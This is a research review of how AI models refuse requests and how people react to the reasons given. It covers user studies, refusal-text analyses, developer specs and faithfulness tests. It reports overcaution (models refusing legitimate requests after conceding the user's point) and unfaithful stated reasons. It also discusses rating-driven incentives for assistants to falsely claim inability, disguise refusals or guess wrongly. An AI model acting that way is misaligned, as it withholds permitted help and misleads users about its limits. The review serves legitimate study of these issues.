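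Telling users under what conditions the assistant would have answered can make the rule harder to enforce. The carer needs to know that the rule depends on age, but someone who wants to get around it could claim that the child is older. A developer might accept that risk for dosing advice, but could reasonably decide to give a less informative reason for refusing weapon instructions and leave more mistaken refusals uncorrected.

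The experiments may also overstate how readily people would accept a refusal. A refused user still lacks what they asked for, which gives them more reason to look for a mistake, much as higher pay did in the maze studies. But the chemistry student can't check the refusal's explanation the way participants in those studies could check the route.

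## User studies of AI refusals with and without reasons

Most studies of how people respond to AI refusals measure whether people find them satisfying or frustrating, and few test whether people can tell which refusals are right. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about the technical limits of language models and one about policies that restrict what they may say. The simplest style was a brief refusal with no reason, and the others were factual, opinionated and diverting. People found the brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

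This doesn't show that people liked having a reason. A diverting refusal points the user towards something else, which they may welcome because it helps them, as mentioning a pharmacist would help the carer. To isolate the effect of a reason, researchers need to compare refusals that differ only in the reason.

### Open and disguised refusals

Zheng and colleagues adapted three kinds of refusal from Wester's study: bare refusals, refusals with a reason, and refusals that offer related information. They added full answers and deliberately vague replies, which they call partial compliance. Their 480 participants used four simulated chatbots and rated 3,840 replies in all.

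Each request was neutral in itself, such as a question about interesting experiments with household chemicals, but the researchers gave the participant an imaginary purpose for asking it. In this example, the harmless purpose was to plan safe lessons as a science teacher, and the harmful one was to cause dangerous reactions at home. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, without access to the purpose.

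The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, which follow from the regression results that Zheng and colleagues report.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Vague reply that hides the refusal | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
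| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

Compared with a bare refusal, giving a reason raised satisfaction by about three quarters of a point and transparency by a point and a half. The transparency gain doesn't show that reasons inform people, because participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. Vague replies that hid the refusal scored slightly higher than open refusals with reasons, so the ratings aren't a reliable measure of how much either reply revealed.

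Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because people preferred it to every other kind of refusal. This is a weak basis, since participants rated each reply immediately and never had to rely on it. A carer who receives a friendly paragraph about why medicines should be spaced properly may think it is all the assistant knows, and not ask a pharmacist. General information can still be useful, and an assistant could provide it and also say what it has left out. Zheng and colleagues did not test that combination, so we don't know how much of the preference depends on hiding the refusal.

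### Whether reasons helped people judge the refusals

The same experiment comes close to testing whether reasons help people tell right refusals from mistaken ones. For some participants, the chatbots answered requests with a harmless purpose and refused those with a harmful one. For the others, they did the reverse. If we count refusals as right when the purpose was harmful and mistaken when it was harmless, we can compare how appropriate people thought each kind was on average. We can also calculate these averages from the published regression results.

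| Kind of refusal | Mistaken refusals | Right refusals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| With a reason | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| With related information | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Vague reply | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

Informative reasons should widen the gap between how appropriate right and mistaken refusals seem. Here the reasons made both seem more appropriate, and mistaken refusals gained more (1.1 points) than right ones (0.7). Satisfaction rose about equally, by 0.78 points for mistaken refusals and 0.74 for right ones. We would expect these results if the reasons reassured people rather than informed them.

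The narrower gap could be due to chance, because each average comes from only about 240 ratings and the researchers did not test this difference. The "right" refusals are also debatable, because some of the requests were as innocent as "How do vaccines work?" and the chatbot had no information showing that the participant was supposed to be writing a misleading speech. Refusing such a question would be a mistake under most developers' rules, whatever the user secretly planned.

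In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people with a harmful purpose were on average less negative about bare refusals and refusals with a reason than people with a harmless purpose. The paper nevertheless concludes that people with a harmful purpose react more negatively to refusals. It bases this on separate regression coefficients for the purpose, the kind of reply, and whether the reply suited the purpose. These are risky to interpret one at a time, because the purpose and whether the chatbot refused together determine whether the reply suited the purpose, so a regression that includes all of them has no unique set of coefficients. The group averages are the same whichever set the software picks.

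Participants could see little need for the reasons, since they already knew the purpose. The reasons also could not show that the assistant had misunderstood a request, because the researchers had GPT-4o write them for refusals that no safety rule had triggered.

The survey also asked how far the chatbot should have complied, given the purpose. The answers directly measure whether people thought a refusal was right, but Zheng and colleagues used them mainly to predict other ratings, such as satisfaction. Comparing the answers for bare and explained refusals would test discrimination better than the appropriateness ratings do.

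### "I can't" and "I won't" in real comparisons

Participants in these experiments didn't need the answers they were refused. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, instead studied people who had written their own requests on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two language models' replies or declare a tie. The data cover 49,938 comparisons, each based on a single request.

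To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that classified the rest. The program separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a lack of ability or information. It matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies it had not seen in training.

| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
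| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | not applicable |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users disliked both ethical and technical refusals, but they disliked ethical ones more. After Pasch adjusted for which models wrote the replies, how long the replies were and how closely their wording matched the request, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points compared with a normal answer, and a technical refusal lowered it by about 21.

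The technical and ethical refusals answered different requests, so the comparison doesn't show that users prefer "I can't" to "I won't". In a typical technical refusal, a user asked for the current price of gold and the model said it had no access to live data. Users can easily believe that, and may know that any figure from the other model was a guess. The ethical category also included refusals that gave no reason. In Pasch's example, a user asks how to hack a computer and the model says only that it cannot help with the request. Ethical refusals may therefore have done worse partly because some of them gave no reason.

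For ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point rise in the win rate. Length made no clear difference for technical refusals. Pasch suggests that users appreciate explanations and alternatives, but length is a poor measure of either, since a long refusal may contain a precise reason, a list of helplines or several sentences about the importance of safety.

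Pasch also checked whether users were more tolerant of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. An automatic OpenAI moderation tool had flagged 30% of the requests that received ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged requests won 7% and lost 55%. If a flag is a rough sign that a refusal was correct, users judged correct refusals somewhat less harshly than mistaken ones.

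However, the models were probably more likely to both refuse when a request was flagged, and a refusal can't lose to a normal answer if the other model also refused. Ties were more common for flagged requests (45%, compared with 38%). A fairer test would include only comparisons in which the other model answered. It would also separate refusals that give reasons from those that don't, because users can often tell from their own request whether a refusal is justified.

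### Reasons that the experimenters made up

Nahar and colleagues isolated the effect of a reason much better. In their experiment with 599 people, every bare refusal used the same short sentence, apart from a slight difference in wording between the two models that supplied the replies. Other participants saw that sentence followed by a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". None of the refusals offered an alternative, so any improvement had to come from the reason.

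Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Among those who saw two refusals in 18 replies, average satisfaction with the refusals was 1.23 without a reason and 1.91 with one. Among those who saw four, it was 1.24 without a reason and 1.41 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving a reason raised satisfaction more when refusals were rarer (p = 0.001 for the difference between the two effects).

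Nahar and colleagues conclude that reasons can't make up for frequent refusals, but repetition of the reasons may also explain their result. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, while people who saw four read each reason twice. The second time, the reason may have looked like a stock phrase. Reasons might still have helped if the assistant had refused just as often but given a different, specific reason each time. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of refusals and the repetition of reasons separately.

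The stated reasons were also untrue. The researchers had a verified answer to every question and showed each one as a refusal equally often, so some people were refused an answer that others received. They also balanced the two reasons across the questions, so the questions on which the assistant had supposedly found conflicting information were no more disputed than the rest.

The reasons therefore contained no information about which questions the assistant could answer, so nobody could have used them to judge a refusal or predict the next one. The whole gain in satisfaction was reassurance, and which reason people read made no detectable difference. This is stronger evidence that refusal reasons can reassure without informing than the earlier experiments on AI advice provide, because these participants were responding to refusals.

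The reasons were not placebic, however. "I found conflicting information" is a factual claim, and someone who believes it may conclude that experts disagree about a settled medical or legal question. An empty reason would not have misled them in this way. The experiment also didn't test any true reasons, so it can't show that they are no better than false ones. A user who looked into the question afterwards might well notice whether the reason was true.

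Even when rare refusals came with a reason, people rated their satisfaction at only 1.91, near the bottom of the scale. The reasons did not make the assistant seem more confident or improve people's overall opinion of it. Averaged over all 18 replies, people who saw two refusals with reasons were slightly less satisfied (3.21) than people whose assistant never refused (3.38). In an exploratory analysis, people who had read reasons later expressed less negative views of AI refusals in general, so the reasons may have had an effect beyond the individual reply.

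People were most satisfied with true answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but still scored them roughly a point and a half higher for satisfaction than refusals. Participants did not need the answers for anything, so a doubtful one may have seemed harmless. The carer might prefer a refusal to a wrong dosing interval, but only if she suspected that the interval was wrong.

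Nahar and colleagues also measured how strongly each person dislikes uncertainty. People who disliked it most were worse at telling true answers from false ones. They also rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the assistants that sometimes did. If a developer tried to please these users by making an assistant refuse less, it would give more false answers to the people least able to spot them.

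In the experiment, participants rated the accuracy of true and false answers, but for refusals they rated only their own satisfaction and how confident the assistant seemed, not whether the refusal was right. A question about whether the assistant could have answered would have been easy to add. The reasons were random, so they could not have improved people's judgement, but the question would have shown whether the reasons made people more willing to believe that the refusals were necessary.

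### What user ratings teach an assistant

These preferences matter because developers use people's ratings to train assistants. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of reply they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. Many reward models assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

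P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In Pasch's figures, technical refusals won about 0.35 times for every loss, and ethical refusals about 0.16 times. If both had faced similar opponents on similar requests, a reward model would learn to score technical refusals higher by roughly ln(0.35 / 0.16), or 0.78. Ignoring ties, it would predict that people prefer "I'm not able to do that" to "I won't do that, because it could hurt someone" about 69% of the time.

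An assistant trained on such scores would have the same incentive to claim it can't help as a manager whose employees accept excuses more readily than justifications. A user who believed the excuse might wait for a better model when they should question a rule or explain their purpose.

The requests in Pasch's data were not similar, so 69% is only an illustration. Users might not believe an assistant that claimed not to know how to pick a lock. To measure the incentive, a study would need to take a single refused request and vary only whether the assistant blamed its rules or its abilities, and none of these studies did that. Analyses of refusal texts can address how often models actually claim inability.

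Besides pleading inability, an assistant can raise its score by hiding a refusal, which people in Zheng's experiment preferred to an open one, or by giving a false answer, which people in Nahar's preferred to an honest refusal. Nahar and colleagues warn about the preference for false answers, using the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and prefers a wrong city to an admission of uncertainty. If developers train an assistant on such preferences, it learns to guess.

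Reward models do not always score replies the way users do. Zheng and colleagues tested five public reward models, and GPT-4o in the same role, on the kinds of reply that their participants had rated. Partial compliance, the kind of refusal users liked most, often received the lowest scores. When the researchers added a harmful purpose to a neutral request, most of the reward models switched from giving higher scores to full and partial answers to giving higher scores to refusals, with or without reasons.

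Zheng and colleagues see this mismatch as a fault in the reward models, and it may partly explain why the nine language models they tested seldom used partial compliance. But a reward model that copied their participants' ratings would train assistants to hide refusals, so the mismatch may have protected users from hidden refusals. It was not a dependable safeguard, because two of the reward models gave full answers the top score on a second set of more obviously harmful requests, whatever the purpose. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may have since changed how they score refusals.

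Developers have a commercial incentive as well, because users can switch to another assistant. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same comparison website, now called LMArena, to model which reply people choose and whether they make a risky request at all. The second choice is easy to overlook because, if refusals teach people not to ask certain questions, the ratings will contain fewer of those questions and the developer will see fewer complaints.

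### Refusals when people seek emotional support

Ratings taken seconds after a refusal may also miss its later effects. *Beyond the Single Turn* studied these effects in mental health support, where a refusal may come when someone is distressed. The researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used language models for support and 21 who were mental health professionals or peer supporters. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

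In the survey, participants read about refusals taken from news reports and Reddit discussions and rated their effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the first hours and 4.07 for days or longer. Participants apparently thought a refusal could hurt at first but do some good later, for example if it led someone to a therapist. Training an assistant on immediate reactions would not account for that later benefit.

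These were opinions about other people's experiences, and only 13 of the users had themselves been refused while seeking support. The researchers note that their examples were mostly negative because people tend to post about bad experiences. Professionals rated the refusals somewhat more helpful than users did (4.07 compared with 3.64), but the groups were small and the ratings varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

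Even if the difference is real, it is unclear who was right. Professionals know more about the risks of bad advice, and users know what it is like to be turned away. There was no agreed answer to compare the ratings with, so we can't tell from them whether either group could recognise a mistaken refusal. In mental health support, whether a refusal was mistaken might depend on what happened to the person afterwards.

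In the interviews, professionals warned that the support users expected from the assistant often didn't match what it was designed to do. Both groups wanted the assistant to explain its limits early, before it refused anything. Someone who already knows that an assistant will stop discussing certain subjects can decide whether to begin a painful conversation with it. Even an accurate reason comes too late for that decision if the assistant gives it only after refusing.

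An early explanation of limits helps only if people can use it to predict what the assistant will refuse, and none of these studies of refusals shows whether they can. A general warning that the assistant "isn't a substitute for professional care" might make people feel well informed without telling them whether they can talk to it about self-harm. To test this, researchers would have to describe a few conversations to people, ask where they expect the assistant to stop, and compare their predictions with what it does.

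## Analyses of the reasons models write when they refuse

Li and colleagues sorted 2,461 refusals by stated reason and found that only 19 cited inability. This is little evidence that training on user ratings teaches models to claim they can't do a task.

The researchers took 200 harmful prompts from two public collections, one of test requests and one of real conversations with chatbots, and sent each prompt to 16 models. For each of the 3,200 replies, they recorded whether the model did the task, what main reason it gave if it refused, and how it worded the refusal. They judged refusal by whether the model did the task, because some models announce a refusal and then answer anyway. If a reply gave several reasons, they counted only the one closest to the words of refusal.

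Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed on every action and reason. GPT-5.5 then labelled the full set using the same instructions. It chose the same reason as the researchers for 94% of the 77 refusals in the hand-labelled sample, which is good enough for broad comparisons.

The models refused 77% of the prompts and complied fully or partly with 21%. A safety filter blocked most of the remaining 2% or so before the model could write anything. The models gave ethical reasons, which include harm and illegality, in 70% of their refusals. They gave no reason in 23%, cited policy in 6% and cited inability in 1%.

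Models probably claim inability more often in ordinary use than in response to harmful prompts, because they have more reason to mention missing files or data. The count of these claims also depends on how people read "can't". Li and colleagues treat "I can't help with that" as giving no reason, but a user could easily read it as a claim of inability.

### Older and newer models

Three models released in 2024, GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote 390 of the 567 bare refusals. Among the other 13 models, only 9% of refusals gave no reason and 84% gave an ethical one.

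The table shows some of the models. An apology or a moral generality can accompany any of the reasons.

| Model | No reason | Policy | Ethics | Apology | Moral generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0% | 8% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 3% | 73% | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 3% | 87% | 4% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 6% | 89% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 3% | 89% | 0% | 1% |
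| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 21% | 75% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 6% | 75% | 61% | 19% |

GPT-4o nearly always refused with the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Its successors usually say what is wrong with the request. When models reasoned at length before replying, the share of refusals without an explanation fell from 18% to 9% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 9% to 15% for GPT-5.3.

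OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in 4% or fewer by early 2026. Among other developers' models, Qwen3-32B still apologised in most of its refusals, and the Llama models never apologised. Dropping the apology makes refusals less polite, but users lose no information about the limit.

When refusing, none of the 16 models used wording that expressed doubt, such as "I don't think I can do this". Yet they refused only 47% of the requests for specialised advice, including medical questions, so some of those requests were presumably borderline. Users couldn't tell this from the firm wording of the refusals.

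### Moral generalities

The closest thing to a placebic reason in these data is what Li and colleagues call a "statement of principle", a broad moral principle that the model has not adapted to the request, such as "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect." The same sentence could follow a refusal to write a racist joke, a threatening letter or a cruel nickname, so it helps the user very little in predicting what else the assistant would refuse.

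Most models used such statements in at most 4% of their refusals. The rate was 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17% to 25% for the Qwen3 models. Across all refusals, the rate was about 6%, and the Qwen3 models wrote roughly three quarters of these statements.

This 6% is a poor estimate of how often refusal reasons are empty. It may be too high because a reply can contain both a platitude and a specific reason, or too low because a reason can refer to the request and still add nothing. In one example that Li and colleagues gave the AI judge, a user asked for cryptocurrency-mining malware that would install itself silently, and the model replied that creating malware is unethical and illegal. That counts as an ethical reason, but the user almost certainly knew it already. Reasons such as "it goes against my programming" count as policy, although they could accompany any refusal and would not satisfy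 the American rules for lenders.

Text analysis can show how closely a reason refers to the request, but not whether the reason is true or what readers learn from it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how users respond. Their prompts were also harmful by design, so most of the refusals were probably right. The data therefore can't show what models write when they refuse by mistake, which is when users most need a good reason.

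### Agreeing with the user and refusing anyway

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests in which the user has a good argument. They used a Google model to write 1,290 messages in which a user wants to get around a rule. Messages about sound rules served as a baseline. In the others, the body that made the rule had no right to make it, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user's circumstances justified an exception. One example is a 1996 ban on satellite dishes, made when they were six feet wide, that now stops people from installing a laptop-sized dish in an area with no other internet service.

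The researchers sent the messages to 18 model configurations. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply gave practical help getting around the rule, and whether it discussed the point that undermined the rule. Replies that offered only sympathy, general information or legal channels counted as refusals. Some of these refusals may have been useful, since a resident might do better to challenge the ban than to hide a dish.

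Models refused 75.4% of the requests that involved a flawed or inapplicable rule and 95.8% of those that involved a sound one. Pattison and colleagues emphasise that models discussed the user's point in 57.5% of the first group but still declined to help. However, that figure includes replies that did help. Among refusals alone, models discussed the user's point in 56.5% of cases.

| | Discussed the user's point | Did not | Total |
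|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Refused | 43% | 33% | 75% |
| Total | 57.5% | 42.5% | 100% |

(Rounded figures may not add up exactly.)

In 43% of the replies, the model discussed the user's argument and still refused. Models discussed the argument in about 61% of the replies that helped, only slightly more often than in the refusals. Across all the models, discussing the argument had little connection with accepting it. The connection could be stronger within individual models, because some helped far more often than others.

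The AI judge also tended to count replies as discussing the user's argument when they had not. Two people checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with it only moderately on this question, but closely on whether the reply had helped. The true share of refusals that discussed the user's argument is therefore probably lower than 56.5%.

A refusal can discuss the user's problem in detail without explaining why the assistant refused. Suppose an assistant tells a resident that a 1996 ban on satellite dishes no longer makes sense, then declines to help hide one. The resident might feel understood, but might also conclude that a stronger argument would have worked. If the assistant refuses all requests to evade housing rules, that conclusion is wrong, and the sympathetic discussion has made the limit harder to see.

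Pattison and colleagues think that the models' ability to reason about rules has little influence on whether they help. Alternatively, the models may have recognised that a rule was bad but thought that breaking it was too risky for the user or someone else. The AI judge found that about 70% of the refusals mentioned a harm separate from the rule, such as legal trouble or physical danger. The researchers consider that figure too high, but even if only half of those mentions were genuine, many refusals gave a reason besides the rule. Risk can't explain all the refusals, though, because models still refused 59.6% of the requests that an automatic check had classified as needing no dangerous knowledge.

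Many of these refusals may also have been right under the developers' own rules. Pattison and colleagues asked whether the rule the user wanted to break deserved to be obeyed, but a developer may forbid help with breaking even a foolish law. This defence is weaker when the rule comes from a landlord or a club.

Refusing less often would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about flawed or inapplicable rules, the highest rate, but it also helped with 33.5% of those about sound rules. Using these as the hit and false-alarm rates gives a d', which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, of 0.63, compared with 1.04 for the pooled results of all 18 configurations.

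### What developers ask for

OpenAI once asked for refusals much like GPT-4o's. An earlier version of its *Model Spec*, quoted in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), said that refusals should typically be one sentence long, with a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't comply. Li and colleagues suggest that cruder safety training may explain the fixed sentences of the older models, but OpenAI may have kept refusals short deliberately. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models against this rule, and most models other than OpenAI's did badly. Claude models often broke it with long refusals that could sound judgmental.

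By October of that year, OpenAI (2025) was asking for a brief explanation instead. It still ruled out preachy refusals, and gave the example of a user who wants racist jokes. In the approved reply, the assistant says that it doesn't write content that insults people based on race or ethnicity. In the rejected one, it says that it can't condone racism and that it is important to treat everyone with kindness. The approved reply is more tactful, and it is more informative because it names the kind of content the assistant won't write.

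OpenAI has since rewritten the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. The new version drops most of the rules about style, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that falsely claimed inability would violate that value, even if users preferred the excuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 wording is still the better guide to the models that Li and Pattison tested, because they all came out before the rewrite.

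Anthropic's constitution lets Claude refuse without giving a reason, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave one in 96% of its refusals and described the request as wrong in 82%.

A short refusal can still be informative. One sentence could tell the carer that the assistant gives dosing times for adults but not for young children. In its 2025 document, OpenAI promises transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, but says it provides this mainly through the document itself. This allows individual refusals to be short, but a user who has just been refused is unlikely to search a long rulebook for the relevant line.

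Tact is more likely than brevity to conflict with openness. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI approves "I can't write explicit sexual content" and rejects "I won't engage with content like that" because it might sound judgmental. But the model is able to write such content, so "can't" is kinder but less accurate. "I don't write explicit sexual content" would be accurate without sounding judgmental.

The conflict is more serious when a user may be in distress. Models called the request wrong in about 40% of their refusals on suicide and self-harm, and Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen a user's shame. A model could say that it won't describe methods and leave out any judgement of the person who asked. Expressions of concern can also sound like accusations. For example, when asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that a user with thoughts of harming others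 should see a mental health professional.

A tactless reason can be useful. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help writing content that makes a competitor look bad. OpenAI rejects the reply "Sorry, I can't help with spreading negative or false information" because it implies, without basis, that the user meant to lie. The reply is insulting, but the user can see from it which mistaken assumption to correct, as the programmer who wanted to kill a process could from the reply about violence.

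## Tests of whether the stated reason explains the refusal

A model can give a specific reason for a refusal that isn't why it refused. For *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim asked a small language model how to blow up a balloon. The model refused, saying that it couldn't explain anything that might cause harm or damage, and advised caution when handling balloons. The phrase "blow up", which also appears in questions about destroying houses, is a much more likely cause of the refusal than the danger of balloons, but the model didn't mention it.

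Models write their replies one word or piece of a word at a time, each based on the text before it. If a reply opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't", the model has already refused before it gives a reason, and it then writes one that fits the refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that a model that doesn't reason before it replies has to settle on a refusal before the first word. The reason may still be correct, because the same feature of the request could produce both the refusal and the reason. But a fluent reason isn't evidence of this, since the model could write an equally fluent one for a refusal that a single word had triggered.

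People also explain choices they didn't make. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers handed people a picture of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest justified the choice as if it were their own.

Researchers test the implications of a stated reason because the model's reply doesn't directly show what caused the refusal. In one test, they change the feature the reason cites and check whether the decision changes too. In another, they check whether the reason helps a reader predict how the model responds to altered requests.

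### Changing the feature that the reason cites

Suppose an assistant refuses the carer's question about two medicines and cites the child's age. A researcher could resend the message with the age changed from two to thirty. If the assistant answers, the age probably mattered. If it still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

Neither result is conclusive. When a request is close to the limit, any small edit may change the decision, so the researcher also needs a control, such as changing the child's name. A request can also break two rules. If the assistant never discusses one of the medicines, changing the age will not change the answer, even though the age alone would have led to a refusal. The stated reason would then be true, but the carer would still be wrong about what she could ask next.

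Rastogi ran this kind of test with several controls. The models rejected candidate answers to a quiz question, such as films or people, rather than refusing requests. The study is still relevant because the models gave reasons for their rejections that Rastogi could check.

Each model read a question and short profiles of four or six options, and chose one. It then had to name an option it had ruled out and state what that option's profile lacked. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* and gave as its reason that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010 and asked again, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. The added sentence was false, but the test still works because the model's stated reason was only that the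 information was missing. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football instead, the model kept its original choice.

Rastogi also added both sentences to the profile of an option that the model hadn't mentioned. Each row of the table compares two edits on the same questions. The counts cover only the questions where just one of the two edits led the model to choose the edited option, and the odds ratio is the first count divided by the second. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons.

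| Models and options | Edits compared | First edit only | Second edit only | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected option | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Same models, four options | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in an unmentioned option | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| Same models, six options | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected option | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.15 |
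| Three other models, four options | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected option | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| First three models, six options | Irrelevant sentence, in the rejected or an unmentioned option | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The first row is the best evidence that the stated reasons had something to do with the choices, and the result holds when any one of the three models is left out. But the effect is small. Across about 380 questions, adding the missing fact changed the choice less than five percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The added facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. Among the third of questions where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and could easily be due to chance.

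Rastogi designed the study mainly around the comparison in the second row. If a missing date of death really counts against an option, supplying one should also help an option that the model hasn't mentioned. The results were in that direction but weren't significant. With six options, the same comparison was significant (22 against 5), but only because of one model. The three other models changed their choices too rarely to confirm or contradict the first result.

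The strongest result, in the last row, does not involve the stated reason. An irrelevant sentence moved the models towards an option they had just rejected more often than towards one they hadn't mentioned. The rejected option was probably their second choice, so a slight disturbance may have been enough to change the choice. A borderline refusal could be just as unstable. A researcher who changed only the child's age, without a control, might attribute a change to the stated reason when any rewording would have caused it.

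About 32% of the specific reasons were wrong because the supposedly missing information was in the profile. Anyone reading the profile could see this, just as the carer can see that the assistant has her child's age wrong.

Rastogi also found that the replies are easy to misread. In 17.1% of the replies that Rastogi could check, an early version of the scoring program mistook the option a model had just rejected for the model's choice. That version would have produced six significant results instead of four. Tests of refusals are open to similar mistakes, because an assistant may say that it can't help and then help anyway. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

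### Predicting the response to altered requests

In the prediction test, a reader sees a request and the model's response, and predicts what the model will do with a slightly different request. The reader does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The difference is the gain in counterfactual simulatability:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The comparison matters because readers can often guess a good deal from the original response alone. If they already predict well, there is also little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

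normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Suppose readers correctly predict the response to 60 of 100 altered requests without an explanation and 70 with one. The gain is 0.10 and the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, so the explanation removes a quarter of the errors. An empty reason should leave accuracy unchanged, and a misleading one can lower it, for example if "your safety matters" leads the carer to wrongly expect a refusal when she asks about her own medicines.

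This test, unlike the first, works even when the reason names no feature that a researcher can change. It also measures something users need, since the carer wants to know what else she can ask. But it is weaker evidence about causes, because an explanation can improve predictions without describing what happened in the model. Mayne and colleagues showed this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Gemma 3 instead of GPT-5, for example). For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For the Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%.

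The models' own explanations were consistently better than other models' explanations, which suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the gain didn't depend on it. For example, two competent models that both predict diabetes will probably both mention blood sugar. Refusals may be different because what a model refuses depends partly on its developer's decisions, and another company's model may lack information about those decisions.

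### Conflicting results from 2026

Three studies from 2026 applied the prediction test to explanations that models gave of their own behaviour, and they reached different conclusions.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Hong and Roth | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model explained | A choice between two answers, mostly based on a short list of facts | An answer to a yes/no general knowledge question | Unexpected behaviour in an open-ended conversation |
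| What changed | One or two of the facts | The wording, context or subject of the question | A part of the prompt that might have caused the behaviour |
| Who predicted | Five AI models | 28 people and two AI models | Five AI models |
| Result | 11% to 37% of errors removed | People gained 2 percentage points, AI models about 15 to 32 | No gain from ordinary explanations |

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. In a typical task, a model used a patient's age, blood pressure and other details to decide whether the patient had heart disease. Every model's explanations helped the AI readers on average, but the normalised gain varied by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The low gain for moral dilemmas is discouraging for explanations of refusals, because most of the refusals Li and colleagues examined cited ethics. However, deciding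 whom a car should hit is very different from deciding whether to answer a question.

One of the dilemmas shows how a stated principle can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. All five AI readers made the wrong prediction in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on which model wrote the explanations.

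Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, both before and after seeing its explanation. The explanation raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Yet average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

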